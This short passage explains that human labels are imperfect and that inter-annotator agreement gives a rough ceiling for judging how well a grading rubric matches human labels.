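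People's labels contain mistakes too, and experts often disagree for good reasons on open-ended questions. If two people independently label part of the set, how often they agree gives a rough idea of how much to trust the labels. If they agree on 80 percent of pairs, a rubric that moves from 81 to 84 percent agreement with one of them may only be matching that person's taste more closely.
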